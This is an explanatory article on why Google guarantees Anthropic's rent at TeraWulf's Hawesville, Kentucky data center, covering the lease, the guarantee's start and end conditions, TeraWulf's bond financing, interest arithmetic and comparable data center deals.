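# Why Google guarantees Anthropic's rent at a Kentucky data center it does not operate

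## The Hawesville project and who pays for what

In November 2026 Google promised to pay Anthropic's rent on a data center in Hawesville, Kentucky, if Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, does not. Such a promise from a financially strong company is usually called a credit backstop, or credit support. The landlord is TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner turned developer that builds, owns and rents out data centers. Anthropic will fill the finished buildings with computers. The leases run for 20 years and carry about $19 billion of rent, as Moadel (2026) reported in *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases* on the day TeraWulf disclosed Google's promise.

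Google does not own, build, rent or operate the Hawesville site. Its main connection is with the tenant, Anthropic. Google owns part of Anthropic, sells it cloud services, designs some of the chips it uses, and competes with it. Google also has a smaller tie to the landlord, TeraWulf. It backed another tenant's leases at TeraWulf's earlier projects and received warrants, which are rights to buy TeraWulf shares at a fixed price, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*.

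### A bitcoin miner and an aluminum smelter

TeraWulf was founded in February 2021 and listed on Nasdaq that December by merging with IKONICS, according to *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. Its co-founders, chief executive Paul Prager and chief technology officer Nazar Khan, both came from Beowulf Energy, an energy infrastructure company. Bitcoin miners run computers around the clock on large amounts of electricity, so they need sites with strong grid connections. AI data centers need the same connections, and their tenants pay rent under long contracts.

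TeraWulf's business has changed quickly. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $76.2 million, about 83% of it from data center leases (Griffin, *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, 2026). Revenue from digital assets fell 69.5% over the year (EconoTimes, *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales*, 2026). Most of the lease income so far comes from Lake Mariner, a campus on the site of a retired coal-fired power plant in New York State. The AI cloud company Fluidstack is a major tenant there.

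TeraWulf chose Hawesville, a small town on the Ohio River, for much the same reason as Lake Mariner. Century Aluminum closed its smelter there in 2022, eliminating more than 600 jobs. Khan told Data Center Frontier that the smelter had drawn roughly 480 megawatts (MW) continuously for forty years, over five independent transmission lines. The lines and a live substation are still in place. New overhead lines can take years to build, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic inks $19B AI data center lease with TeraWulf* (2026), so a site that already has them can open much sooner than one that doesn't. TeraWulf bought the property in February 2026 for $200 million in cash, gave the seller a 6.8% stake in the subsidiary developing it, and named the campus Justified Data.

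Under a March 2026 contract, two cooperative utilities, Big Rivers and Kenergy, are to supply the data center with up to 482 MW. According to TeraWulf's *Energy Plan Submitted to the Kentucky Energy and Environment Cabinet*, Big Rivers buys the power on the regional wholesale market and TeraWulf repays the full cost plus fees. TeraWulf therefore bears the whole risk of high power prices under the contract, but Anthropic may end up paying much of the bill, since data center landlords commonly recover power costs from their tenants. The utilities also require TeraWulf to put up security worth twice its highest expected monthly bill, in case it fails to pay. When TeraWulf filed the plan in August 2026, the contract still needed approval from the Kentucky Public Service Commission, and the project had met local opposition (Skibell, 2026, *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky*).

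### The lease, the builder and the schedule

TeraWulf (2026) announced the Anthropic lease on 6 July 2026. It covers about 401 MW of critical IT load, meaning the power available to the computers. The utility contract is for 482 MW, and most of the difference goes to cooling and other overhead. TeraWulf gave a lower figure of about 370 MW in an answer to Kentucky's attorney general, but its announcements since July have used 401 MW. Skibell compares the load to that of a medium-size city.

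The $19 billion averages $950 million a year over 20 years, or about $2.4 million a year per megawatt. Actual payments will vary because Anthropic starts to pay for each part of the campus when TeraWulf delivers it, and Data Center Frontier notes that the rent reflects built-in increases. Anthropic may renew twice, for five years each time, which would keep it in Hawesville for up to 30 years.

The campus will have three buildings, each with several data halls, which are rooms that the landlord hands over to the tenant as units. A hall's commencement date is the day its lease takes effect. TeraWulf described a single lease in July, but by November it was describing leases across the three buildings, with a separate Google agreement for each.

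Fluor, a large American engineering firm, is the builder. In March 2026 it announced a limited notice to proceed, which let it start master planning and pre-construction work before the parties had settled a full contract. The full contract followed on 4 November, the same day as Google's promise, and makes Fluor responsible for engineering, procurement and construction. Obando (2026) reports in *Fluor wins EPC contract on $4B Kentucky data center campus* that the contract's value is undisclosed and that early construction has begun.

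According to Griffin's summary of TeraWulf's November earnings call, Khan said that the contract protects TeraWulf on cost and schedule, but that the two companies were still working out the guaranteed maximum price, the ceiling above which the builder normally absorbs overruns. At the time, crews were driving pilings, the drawings were about 90% complete, and TeraWulf expected to have all the equipment with long delivery times settled by the end of the year.

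TeraWulf plans to hand over the halls in phases from late 2027 through the second quarter of 2028. In July it said the campus would reach its full 401 MW by "early 2028", so the end date has either slipped by a few months or become more exact. Any delay matters to whoever finances the project, because a hall earns no rent until it is ready.

### How the money moves

In a leased AI data center, the developer finds the site and the power, borrows money, and builds and runs the facility. The tenant pays rent and supplies the computers, which cost far more than the building. TeraWulf estimated its own share of the Hawesville project at $3.5 billion to $4.0 billion in the August plan, and had raised that estimate somewhat by November. It put Anthropic's spending on server racks and other computing equipment at about $10 billion.

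Most of TeraWulf's share comes from lenders and the rest from its own funds. In April 2026 it sold new shares for about $1.04 billion, partly to pay for Hawesville. In July it agreed to sell its half of a Texas project for about $530 million, and it plans to put the money into sites it owns outright. Prager said in November that TeraWulf had all the equity (owner's money) the current plan needs and that debt would cover the rest. *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company was preparing in early December to sell about $5 billion of bonds.

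| Party | What it does | What it pays | What it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf (developer) | Owns, builds and operates the campus | Construction, power, interest and repayment of debt | Rent |
| Anthropic (tenant) | Rents the halls and installs the computers | About $19 billion of rent over 20 years; about $10 billion for computers | Use of about 401 MW |
| Fluor (builder) | Designs, procures and constructs three buildings | Its own crews and suppliers | The contract price |
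| Lenders | Finance most of the construction | The loan, years before the rent is in full flow | Interest and repayment out of the rent |
| Google (guarantor) | Stands behind Anthropic's rent | Nothing, unless Anthropic defaults | Its possible gains are the subject of later sections |

The lenders provide their money while the site is still full of pilings, but the first rent arrives in late 2027 at the earliest. After that, they depend on one tenant's payments for many years.

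### Why the rent needs a guarantor

The borrowing for Hawesville is project debt, which TeraWulf is to repay from the income of this project alone. Companies usually arrange this by giving each project its own subsidiary, which signs the lease, takes out the loans and owns little else. TeraWulf has done this with Raylan Data, which is Anthropic's landlord. Raylan Data also took out a $500 million bridge loan that TeraWulf arranged in March 2026, a short-term loan meant to last until permanent financing is in place. The securities filing, which Boardroom Alpha reproduces, names a sister company, Justified DataPower, as "Real Estate Guarantor".

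Project debt protects the rest of TeraWulf if Hawesville fails, so lenders study the lease very closely because it is nearly all they can rely on for repayment. The parent company could not easily rescue them anyway. Its stock market value was about $5.8 billion on 4 November, not much more than the bonds it was about to sell. TeraWulf expects its leases to bring in about $700 million a year by the end of March 2027, but much of that will come from Lake Mariner, which has $3.2 billion of its own bonds to repay.

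So the lenders need to know whether Anthropic will pay, and they would normally look at a credit rating. Agencies such as Moody's, S&P and Fitch grade borrowers by how likely they are to pay their debts. A grade of BBB- (Baa3 at Moody's) or higher is investment grade, which means the agency considers default fairly unlikely. Bonds rated lower are called high-yield or junk bonds, and they pay more interest because they are riskier. Bloomberg's *Google-Linked TeraWulf Seeks $3 Billion Debt for Data Center* (2025) gives BB to CCC as the usual range for junk.

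TeraWulf's Lake Mariner bonds pay 7.75% interest and had a Google backstop, though for a different tenant. Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025) reported that Moody's rated the bonds Ba2 and Fitch rated them BB. Both ratings are two steps below investment grade.

Anthropic had no investment-grade rating when it signed the lease or when Google guaranteed the rent. It is a young company and first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its business may well grow for decades, but the lease runs until 2047 or 2048, and nobody can say with much confidence what an AI company will earn in the 2040s. If Anthropic paid for five years and then stopped, about $14 billion of rent would go unpaid, at the average rate. TeraWulf would own three very specialized buildings in a small Kentucky town and would have to find another tenant that needed 400 MW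 and would pay as much. If Anthropic had failed because of a downturn across the AI business, such a tenant could be hard to find.

A guarantee deals with this by adding a second company that promises to pay if the original debtor does not, so a lender can rely on whichever of the two is stronger. TeraWulf seems to have planned on a guarantee from the start. In its July announcement, it said it expected "an investment-grade credit" to support the lease, without naming one, and four months later this turned out to be Google. Patrick Fleury, TeraWulf's chief financial officer, then said the support strengthened "our ability to pursue competitive long-term debt."

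Google guarantees Anthropic's rent, not TeraWulf's bonds. The difference matters most during construction, because Google's obligation for each building begins only when the last data hall in it reaches its commencement date. Moadel notes that TeraWulf and its lenders bear the risk if Fluor runs late or costs rise before then.

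## What Google has promised, when it starts and when it ends

Google signed three credit support agreements for Hawesville on 4 November 2026, one for each building. According to 智东西, which draws on TeraWulf's disclosures, the other parties to all three are Anthropic, TeraWulf and two TeraWulf subsidiaries, Raylan Data (the landlord) and Justified DataPower. Because each building has its own agreement, Google's duty to pay can begin for one building while it owes nothing for the other two.

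### What Google does if Anthropic defaults

Google has to act only if Anthropic misses a lease payment or becomes insolvent, and only after Google receives a notice in the agreed form. It can then pay the rent due and replace Anthropic as tenant. Under certain conditions, which 智东西 does not list, Google can instead pay a termination fee, and it then has a right to the equity of Raylan Data.

At Hawesville, Google would either clear the arrears and become the new tenant, owing the later rent itself, or settle with a lump sum. The landlord would get money under either option, but the amount and timing could be very different. Saying that Google would pay Anthropic's rent is therefore a slight simplification. In the simplest kind of rent guarantee, the guarantor covers each missed payment as it falls due and the tenant stays the same.

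Google's first guarantee for TeraWulf, which covered Fluidstack's leases at Lake Mariner, worked in much the same way. According to TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that listed American companies file after important events, a default by Fluidstack would require Google either to pay the termination fee or to pay the rent due and take over the lease, whichever it chose. The Hawesville agreements look a little stricter, since Google can use the termination fee only under certain conditions. However, the 2025 notice is a short summary of a longer contract and may leave out similar conditions.

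### How much Google could owe, and what it charges

The $19 billion that headlines often put next to Google's name is Anthropic's total rent, not money that TeraWulf has raised, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 points out in *谷歌为190亿美元AI数据中心租约提供信用支持，Anthropic算力支出激增77%* (2026). It may not be Google's maximum liability either.

On the day of the announcement, a Chinese newswire reported that Google would back only part of Anthropic's lease or performance obligations (财联社's *谷歌将为TeraWulf项目中部分Anthropic义务提供兜底担保* (2026)). "Part" could mean up to a maximum sum, or it could mean that Google guarantees the rent but not a tenant's other duties, such as repairs. Google has limited its backing before. At Lake Mariner in August 2025, it backed $1.8 billion of leases worth about $3.7 billion, or just under half. The same share of the Hawesville rent would be about $9 billion, but the parties may well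 have agreed on different terms. Neither 智东西 nor Faisal gives a cap.

Anthropic and TeraWulf both pay Google for the guarantee, according to Faisal, citing the Financial Times. At Lake Mariner, Google took warrants instead. Faisal does not say how large the fee is or how the two companies split it.

The fee is hard to guess because guarantors usually charge a percentage, and the result depends on what they apply it to. A fee of 1% a year would come to $9.5 million on one year's average rent, but $190 million on the full $19 billion. The total also depends on whether Google charges from the day it signed or only while its promise is in force, in which case it may not collect for long.

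### When the promise takes effect

Each agreement binds Google only from the commencement date of the last data hall in its building, so none will be in force before late 2027.

Faisal instead writes that the backstop starts once "the last data hall is running". If that means the last hall on the whole campus, Google would cover nothing until about the second quarter of 2028. But 智东西 and Moadel both tie each start to a single building's lease, which better explains why there are three agreements. A commencement date can also come before a hall is running, because Anthropic may still need time to install its computers.

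Under this rule, each building has no guarantee from Google between the opening of its first hall and its last. In a building with four equal halls that open a month apart, Anthropic would start paying rent three months before Google's guarantee took effect. If the building is a third of the campus, its full rent averages about $26 million a month, and Anthropic would owe roughly $40 million over those three months. That is a small amount for a project of this size. Lenders face a bigger risk if Anthropic fails during that time, because they might then have no guarantor for the remaining 20 years of the lease.

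Google presumably wanted the late start because it keeps the construction risk with TeraWulf and its lenders. If Google had to step in as tenant, it would also take on a finished building.

### When it ends

Google's promise lasts until Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade rating for three months, which TeraWulf expects in 2028, according to Faisal. The guarantee could therefore last less than a year, although the leases run for 20 years. It will be the long-term guarantee that Moadel's article describes only if Anthropic takes a long time to get the rating.

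The guarantee's short life makes it less likely that Google will have to pay, but a default while it is in force could still cost Google far more than a few months' rent. If Anthropic failed in the autumn of 2028 without having met the rating condition, Google might have to take over leases with more than 19 years to run, or pay whatever termination fee the agreements set.

It isn't clear what rating counts as "strong", because Faisal does not give the exact threshold or the number of agencies that have to agree. The agencies have ten investment-grade ratings, which at S&P run from AAA down to BBB-. Google is near the top, with AA+ from S&P and Aa2 from Moody's, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Google выступит поручителем по кредиту TeraWulf при строительстве ЦОД для Anthropic* (2026). The word "strong" suggests that Anthropic needs a rating above BBB-, though probably not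 one as high as Google's. This could matter quite soon, because if Anthropic's first rating were BBB-, it would be an investment-grade company but Google might still have to guarantee its rent.

Faisal reports that Blackstone, a large investment firm, has told investors that Anthropic may not get an investment-grade rating right after its listing. Anthropic listed on 19 November and, according to Faisal, had still not earned the rating on 4 December.

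Blackstone's doubt is compatible with TeraWulf's forecast. Anthropic needs the rating by about the end of September 2028, nearly two years after the listing, for the guarantee to end that year. The listing raised about $81 billion, which should help, but rating agencies also consider whether a company will earn enough to meet its commitments year after year. TeraWulf's forecast also deserves some caution because it appeared while the company was preparing to sell bonds, whose buyers will want to hear that Anthropic's credit is improving.

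The end of the guarantee would be mixed news for the bondholders. They would lose a guarantor rated AA+ and depend on Anthropic alone, whose rating might be several steps lower. Neither Faisal nor 智东西 mentions a clause that would restore the guarantee if an agency later downgraded Anthropic.

### How it differs from other kinds of support

People often use "backstop" loosely, for several arrangements that would put Google in quite different positions.

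| Arrangement | What Google would have to do | Does it apply at Hawesville? |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee of TeraWulf's bonds | Pay the bondholders if TeraWulf does not | No. Google answers for what Anthropic owes its landlord |
| Guarantee of completion | Pay to finish the buildings, or repay lenders if the work stops | No. Google's duty starts only after the last hall in a building is ready |
| Loan | Hand over money now and get it back with interest | No. TeraWulf plans to borrow from bond investors |
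| Lease | Pay rent and use the halls from the start | No, unless Google takes over a lease after a default |

Google's obligation is triggered if Anthropic defaults or becomes insolvent, according to 智东西. Reports make mistakes most often when they describe the bonds. ServerNews, relaying the trade publication Data Centre Dynamics, names the wrong debtor when it writes that Google is ready to take responsibility for the debt if TeraWulf fails to make its payments.

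Google has guaranteed Anthropic's rent payments to Raylan Data, but it has made no promise about the money Raylan Data must pay out, including what it owes lenders under the bridge loan. These obligations are easy to confuse because the guarantee is meant to help TeraWulf borrow, and Raylan Data both collects the rent and owes the lenders.

The ratings of the Lake Mariner bonds also suggest that Google did not guarantee them in full. Agencies normally rate a fully guaranteed bond close to its guarantor, but they rated these as junk, nine or ten steps below Google. Google's backstop still attracted investors, who placed more than $10 billion of orders for $3.2 billion of bonds, Bloomberg reported. TeraWulf plans to sell high-yield bonds for Hawesville as well, but the agencies had not yet rated them in early December.

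### Who loses in four cases

The cases below assume that TeraWulf sells the bonds as planned.

If construction stopped in 2027, before any building was complete, Google would pay nothing, because none of its agreements would have taken effect. Anthropic would owe no rent for halls it had not received. The first losses would fall on TeraWulf, which plans to put about $1 billion of its own money into the project alongside roughly $5 billion of bonds. If the half-built campus then sold for less than TeraWulf owed, the bondholders would bear the rest of the loss. Fluor might cover some of it if the stoppage were its fault, but that depends on a construction contract whose maximum price had not been settled in November.

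Lake Mariner's lenders had a little more protection before Google's guarantee took effect. Google pledged its TeraWulf warrants for their benefit during that period, according to TeraWulf's 2025 notice. At Hawesville, Google receives a fee but no warrants, so it has none to pledge.

If work stopped after TeraWulf had finished one building, Google would guarantee the rent for that building only. The lenders would then have about a third of the planned rent to repay a debt meant to pay for the whole campus.

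Suppose Anthropic stops paying when three of a building's four halls are open and the fourth is a month from completion. On a plain reading, Google would owe nothing for this building. TeraWulf would lose the rent, and the bondholders would lose too if TeraWulf ran out of cash before it found another tenant. TeraWulf would have a claim against Anthropic for the unpaid rent, but the claim might be worth little if Anthropic were insolvent. If another building were already complete, its own agreement would be in force, and Google would have to act if Anthropic defaulted on that lease.

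TeraWulf might finish the fourth hall after the default and argue that Google's promise had now taken effect. The published terms do not settle whether that argument would work. It depends on whether a hall can reach its commencement date when the tenant has already defaulted, and on whether Google covers rent that went unpaid before its promise began. 智东西 and Moadel do not address either point. Bond buyers will probably want a clear answer, since TeraWulf plans to hand over the halls in phases over several months.

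**Anthropic gets the rating before the last building opens.** If Anthropic got a strong rating in August 2027 and kept it through November, it would meet the condition for ending the guarantee before any building was ready. The most natural reading is that Google's promise would lapse without taking effect. But the three months of holding the rating might count only once an agreement is in force, in which case Google would back each building's rent for at least three months. The same question arises for the last building if Anthropic gets the rating by about the end of March 2028.

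If the promise lapses, Google no longer has to cover the rent under these agreements if Anthropic doesn't pay. TeraWulf and its bondholders would then bear the whole risk that Anthropic's finances weaken later in the lease, unless the agreements contain a clause that reinstates the promise.

TeraWulf could miss a bond payment even while Anthropic pays its rent, if running the campus cost much more than TeraWulf expected or if it could not refinance the bonds when they fell due. The Lake Mariner bonds mature in 2030, five years after TeraWulf issued them. If the Hawesville bonds have a similar term, TeraWulf will probably have to refinance much of the debt in the early 2030s, with most of the lease still to run.

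Google would owe the bondholders nothing, because Anthropic has not defaulted. TeraWulf could lose its stake in the project, and the bondholders would bear any loss beyond that. They would still be better off than in the other defaults, because the campus would have a paying tenant and they could probably sell it or keep collecting the rent. If Google's promise were still in force, they would want it to pass to the buildings' next owner. Lenders usually arrange such transfers in advance, but neither 智东西 nor Faisal describes what happens to the promise if Raylan Data changes hands this way.

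## How the guarantee helps TeraWulf borrow

TeraWulf began selling about $5.25 billion of five-year bonds for Hawesville on 7 December 2026, according to Ad Valorem's *The AI Debt Squeeze* (2026), an AI-generated summary that draws on Bloomberg. TeraWulf is adding about $1 billion of its own money. The interest rate had not been set as of 8 December. TeraWulf is selling the bonds as high-yield debt, even though Google, one of the strongest borrowers in the world, guarantees the rent meant to repay them.

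### From the rent to the bond

Interest compensates a bond's buyer for waiting and for the risk of losing money. Suppose government debt pays 4% a year, and a lender thinks a company has a 4% chance of defaulting within the year and would repay 40 cents on the dollar if it did. The lender would need to charge about 6.7% to match the return on government debt on average. If the chance of default fell to 1%, about 4.6% would be enough. Real lenders also charge extra for uncertainty, but a guarantee still lowers the rate by making a loss less likely.

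Lenders to a project focus on the rent rather than the developer, and here the rent depends on Anthropic. Once Google's agreement for a building is in force, the rent stops only if Anthropic and Google both fail to pay. That is no more likely than Google failing to pay, however closely the two companies' finances are linked.

S&P rates Google AA+, its second-highest grade, and Moody's rates it Aa2, its third-highest. Lenders can therefore treat the guaranteed rent almost as if Google owed it, subject to any cap and to the termination fee.

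Google would pay the landlord, so the bondholders also need a claim on the landlord. For the Lake Mariner bonds, The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf Plans Record $3.2B Notes Offering to Fund AI Data Center Expansion* (2025) describes such a claim, with guarantees from the borrower's subsidiaries and a first claim on nearly all of their assets. If the Hawesville bonds have similar security, their holders would be paid before TeraWulf's shareholders, whether the rent comes from Anthropic or Google.

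Google's earlier guarantees for TeraWulf were also about as large as the debt, and much smaller than the total rent. At Lake Mariner, Google eventually backed $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations, according to *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements With Fluidstack*, a notice from TeraWulf's law firm, Paul, Weiss. The bond was also $3.2 billion. In Abernathy, Texas, where TeraWulf and Fluidstack formed a joint venture, Google backed $1.3 billion of lease obligations (Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership With Fluidstack*), and the venture sold $1.3 billion of bonds.

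If the companies followed the same pattern at Hawesville, Google's maximum would be about $5.25 billion. It would be much higher, about $9 billion, if Google backed the same share of the rent as it did at Lake Mariner in August 2025. Both figures are guesses, but the difference would matter less to lenders than the headlines suggest, because lenders need only enough to repay the bonds and have no claim to the rest of the 20 years of rent.

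### Why the bonds are still high-yield

The five-year bonds should mature in late 2031. Google's guarantee will not fully apply for roughly the first 18 months, while TeraWulf is building. If Anthropic then gets its rating when TeraWulf expects, Google may guarantee the rent for less than one year of the bonds' term.

Google's guarantee ends only when Anthropic gets an investment-grade rating, which would mean that the rating agencies consider it a fairly safe payer. The News International's *AI data center developer TeraWulf announces high-yield debt sale* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the sale is structured around the expectation that Anthropic will get this rating soon. If it doesn't, the guarantee stays in place and continues to protect lenders.

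Construction is a bigger problem because TeraWulf has to pay interest before the campus earns anything, and Google's guarantee doesn't cover that interest or the cost of delays. At 7.75%, the rate on the Lake Mariner bonds, interest on $5.25 billion is about $34 million a month. TeraWulf will probably set aside part of the money it raises to pay it. If the whole campus opened three months late, TeraWulf would need about $100 million more for interest, plus the cost of fixing whatever had gone wrong on the site.

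This risk remains even when the tenant itself is a strong payer. In June 2026 Cipher Digital, another former bitcoin miner, sold $810 million of bonds to finish a 100 MW data center in West Texas that Amazon is to lease for 15 years. Amazon's credit is far better than Anthropic's, and lenders to that project do not have to consider when a guarantee begins or ends, but the bonds were still junk bonds (Stanciuc, 2026, *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds*).

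However, developers of this kind can sell investment-grade bonds. Hut 8, which also began in bitcoin mining, sold $4.25 billion of them for its Beacon Point data center in the same month (Hut 8, 2026). Rating agencies consider who pays the rent, the builder's contract, the protection against delay, and how much of the debt the rent will repay before the bonds mature. Hawesville is weak on the last three. TeraWulf and Fluor had not agreed on the maximum price in November, Google's guarantee starts only when each building is complete, and most of the principal will still be owed in 2031.

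### How the borrowing grew

In July 2026, TeraWulf planned to raise about $3.5 billion of debt for Hawesville. Part of it was to be a leveraged loan, a loan that banks arrange for a company with a low credit rating or a lot of debt and then sell to investors. TeraWulf had never used that market before, according to 金融界's *TeraWulf(WULF.US)拟融资35亿美元建设AI数据中心 首次进军杠杆贷款市场* (2026). By December the plan had become a bond sale that was 50% larger, still led by Morgan Stanley.

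The cost estimates rose over the same months, though they do not all measure the same thing. TeraWulf based its August estimate of $3.5 billion to $4.0 billion on the lower capacity of about 370 MW and a cost of $9.5 million to $10 million per megawatt of critical IT load, which it drew from its experience at Lake Mariner and Abernathy. At the 401 MW in the lease announcement, the same unit cost gives $3.8 billion to $4.0 billion.

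By November the estimate was $4 billion to $4.5 billion, as Moadel reported, or about $10 million to $11 million per megawatt. The larger capacity explains some of the increase, but the cost per megawatt has probably risen too.

The bonds and TeraWulf's own money total about $6.25 billion, roughly $2 billion more than the November estimate. Faisal takes the increase as a sign of how quickly AI infrastructure costs are climbing, but interest probably explains part of it too. A company that sells bonds normally receives all the money at the start and pays interest on all of it, including money it will not spend for a year. At 7.75%, 18 months of interest on $5.25 billion comes to about $610 million. TeraWulf can offset a little of this by investing the unspent cash and collecting rent from the first halls.

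That leaves well over $1 billion. Some of it could be fees, reserves that lenders require, or a margin for overruns. Some could repay the $500 million bridge loan, although spending from that loan may already be counted in the November estimate. TeraWulf's building costs may also have risen again. A lower interest rate reduces the amount TeraWulf has to raise. Each percentage point saves nearly $80 million over the 18 months of construction.

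### How much debt the rent can support

Each percentage point of interest costs $50 million a year on $5 billion, and $52.5 million on the full $5.25 billion. At 7.75%, TeraWulf would pay about $388 million a year on $5 billion, or $407 million on $5.25 billion. Anthropic's rent averages $950 million a year, about 2.3 times the larger interest bill.

The early years will be tighter than the average because the rent increases over time. Neither TeraWulf nor Anthropic has published the rate of increase. If the total is $19 billion, the first full year's rent would be about $707 million with a 3% annual increase, or about $782 million with 2%.

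TeraWulf must also pay to run the campus. In its August plan, it expects about 95 full-time employees and more than $15 million of local property tax in the first full year. It also expects the school district's 3% tax on electricity to raise about $7 million a year and the state's 6% tax to raise about $14 million. Both figures imply electricity purchases of about $233 million a year.

The table uses $5.25 billion of bonds at 7.75%. It assumes that running costs other than power take 15% of the rent, which is meant to be a cautious estimate.

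| Case | Left to pay interest, per year | Times the interest bill |
|---|---|---|
| Average rent, no running costs | $950 million | 2.3 |
| First-year rent with 3% annual increases, no running costs | $707 million | 1.7 |
| First-year rent after running costs other than power | $601 million | 1.5 |
| The same, if TeraWulf also had to pay for power out of the rent | $368 million | 0.9 |

The last case would make the project very hard to finance, so TeraWulf is unlikely to have agreed to it. The Lake Mariner leases are a partial guide. *TeraWulf Jumps 22% on $3.7B AI Hosting Deal* describes them as modified gross leases with annual increases. In a modified gross lease, the landlord and tenant divide the running costs. The split matters a lot to a lender because power at Hawesville costs about a third of the first year's rent.

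Hawesville will also have more debt relative to its rent than TeraWulf's earlier projects did. The bonds are about 5.5 times the average yearly rent, compared with 4.8 times at Lake Mariner and 3.4 times at Abernathy. Lenders may accept this because the lease lasts 20 years. The Lake Mariner leases run for ten, with options to extend, so lenders there have less time to be repaid from rent.

The rent looks sufficient to repay the $5.25 billion debt over the full lease, but the debt is due in late 2031. Equal yearly payments over 20 years at 7.75% would be about $525 million, and even the first year's rent after running costs is about $601 million. Between mid-2028, when the last halls open, and late 2031, TeraWulf would have perhaps $760 million left after running costs and interest, on the same assumptions and before tax. It would then have to borrow again to repay the remaining $4.5 billion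 or so.

By that time the campus should be running, and Ad Valorem expects that TeraWulf could refinance much more cheaply once Anthropic has its rating. This seems right if Anthropic is still financially strong in 2031, because the buildings would be finished, and construction is the main reason the first bonds are expensive. But if Anthropic had gained the rating, released Google and then lost the rating, TeraWulf would be trying to borrow $4.5 billion with a weak tenant and possibly no guarantor.

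A lower interest rate saves TeraWulf money and also increases the amount that lenders will provide. Suppose lenders want the first year's income after running costs to be at least 1.4 times the interest. TeraWulf could then borrow about $5.5 billion at 7.75%, but only $4.3 billion at 10%. At the higher rate, it would have to find more than $1 billion elsewhere, as much as it is already putting in. A company of TeraWulf's size could not easily have raised that much by selling new shares.

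### What other deals suggest the guarantee is worth

Nobody knows what interest rate TeraWulf would have paid to borrow for Hawesville without Google's guarantee. Other data center deals give some idea, but they differ in date, size, site and tenant as well as in who guarantees the rent.

| Borrower and site | Date | Amount | Who pays the rent | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf, Lake Mariner | October 2025 | $3.2 billion | Fluidstack, with Google's backing | 7.75% |
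| TeraWulf and Fluidstack, Abernathy | December 2025 | $1.3 billion | Fluidstack, with Google's backing | 7.25% |
| Cipher, West Texas | June 2026 | $810 million | Amazon | About 6.25% |
| Applied Digital | June 2026 | $1.59 billion | CoreWeave | 7% |
| TeraWulf, Hawesville | December 2026 | About $5.25 billion | Anthropic, with Google's backing until it has the rating | Not yet set |

The Abernathy rate comes from Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Joint Venture Completes $1.3 Billion Senior Secured Notes Offering* (2025). The Applied Digital rate comes from Stan's *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (2026). Applied Digital is another data center developer, and CoreWeave is an AI cloud company with far weaker credit than Amazon or Google.

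The two June deals make the best comparison because they came within days of each other. Lenders charged 0.75 percentage points less when the tenant was Amazon than when it was CoreWeave. The gap was much wider the previous autumn, at about 2.25 points. TeraWulf paid 7.75% in October 2025 with Google's backing, and Applied Digital paid about 10% in November, according to Stan.

On $5.25 billion, gaps of that size would be worth about $39 million and $118 million a year. This is a reasonable but rough range for what Google's guarantee saves at Hawesville. Cipher was borrowing a much smaller sum to finish its building, which probably lowered its rate for reasons unrelated to Amazon. Some of the rates are coupons, the interest a bond pays on its face value. Others are yields, which also account for the price buyers pay, and the two can differ noticeably.

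Interest rates across the market can also move by more than the guarantee lowers them. Applied Digital's rate fell by three percentage points between November 2025 and June 2026 without a Google guarantee. Even the two bonds that combined TeraWulf, Fluidstack and Google have rates half a point apart, although they were issued within two months of each other. So the rate at Hawesville would not by itself show how much lenders value Google's promise.

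Conditions worsened again in the autumn of 2026. JPMorgan downgraded Applied Digital's bonds in October (Moadel, 2026, *Applied Digital Sinks 4% as Rotation Out of Debt-Funded AI Builders Extends*). According to Ad Valorem, companies then sold no AI-related junk bonds for about two months, until TeraWulf and Applied Digital both returned on 7 December. Buyers also had plenty of AI-related debt to choose from, since companies had already raised about $335 billion of it by early July, more than twice as much as in the same period of 2025, according to 金融界.

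Anthropic's backing did not make borrowing cheap for Volta, which was seeking $5 billion of debt in October for a project in Norway. *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) reported high interest rates and a provision tied to a credit rating, and took these terms as evidence that lenders were nervous. The deal came five weeks before Anthropic's listing, so lenders may see the company as safer now. A project in another country, with another developer, also carries different risks. Still, Volta's terms suggest that TeraWulf had good reason to want another company to back Anthropic's rent.

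TeraWulf's older debt may be the best guide to the interest rate on the new bonds. Faisal reports that Fleury, the finance chief, pointed out in early December 2026 that the company's first project bond was yielding about 7%. That is below the 7.75% coupon, so investors were paying somewhat more than face value. The yield reflects that month's nervous market, and the bond is for Lake Mariner, which has the same developer and also has a Google-backed tenant. But Lake Mariner already has halls open and collects rent, while Hawesville is at an early stage of construction. Lenders will probably want more than 7% for the new bonds, so 7.75% is a plausible figure for the sums above, though the rate could well be higher.

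For this project the guarantee is probably worth more than the June gap suggests, because investors pay most for safety when they are worried. But its late start and early end reduce its value, since Amazon's rent at Cipher's site has no such gaps. Google's backing may also attract buyers who would otherwise stay away, as Bloomberg's account of the Lake Mariner sale suggests. TeraWulf has $5.25 billion to sell after a two-month pause, so it may care about attracting those buyers as much as about the interest rate.

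Google's fee for the guarantee reduces any saving. If the fee were 1% of the bond amount, it would be $52.5 million a year, which is more than the low estimate of the saving but less than half the high estimate. Anthropic pays part of the fee, though, so TeraWulf could still benefit even if the saving were small.

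## What Google gains as a shareholder in Anthropic

The saving on interest goes to TeraWulf first, and Google's fee may be modest. Google's stake in the tenant, Anthropic, is worth much more. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Google owned 13.4% of the company after its stock market listing in November 2026. That is about 1.77 billion shares, worth $147 billion at the listing price of $83. Each $1 rise in Anthropic's share price therefore adds about $1.77 billion to the value of Google's stake, nearly twice the average annual rent at Hawesville.

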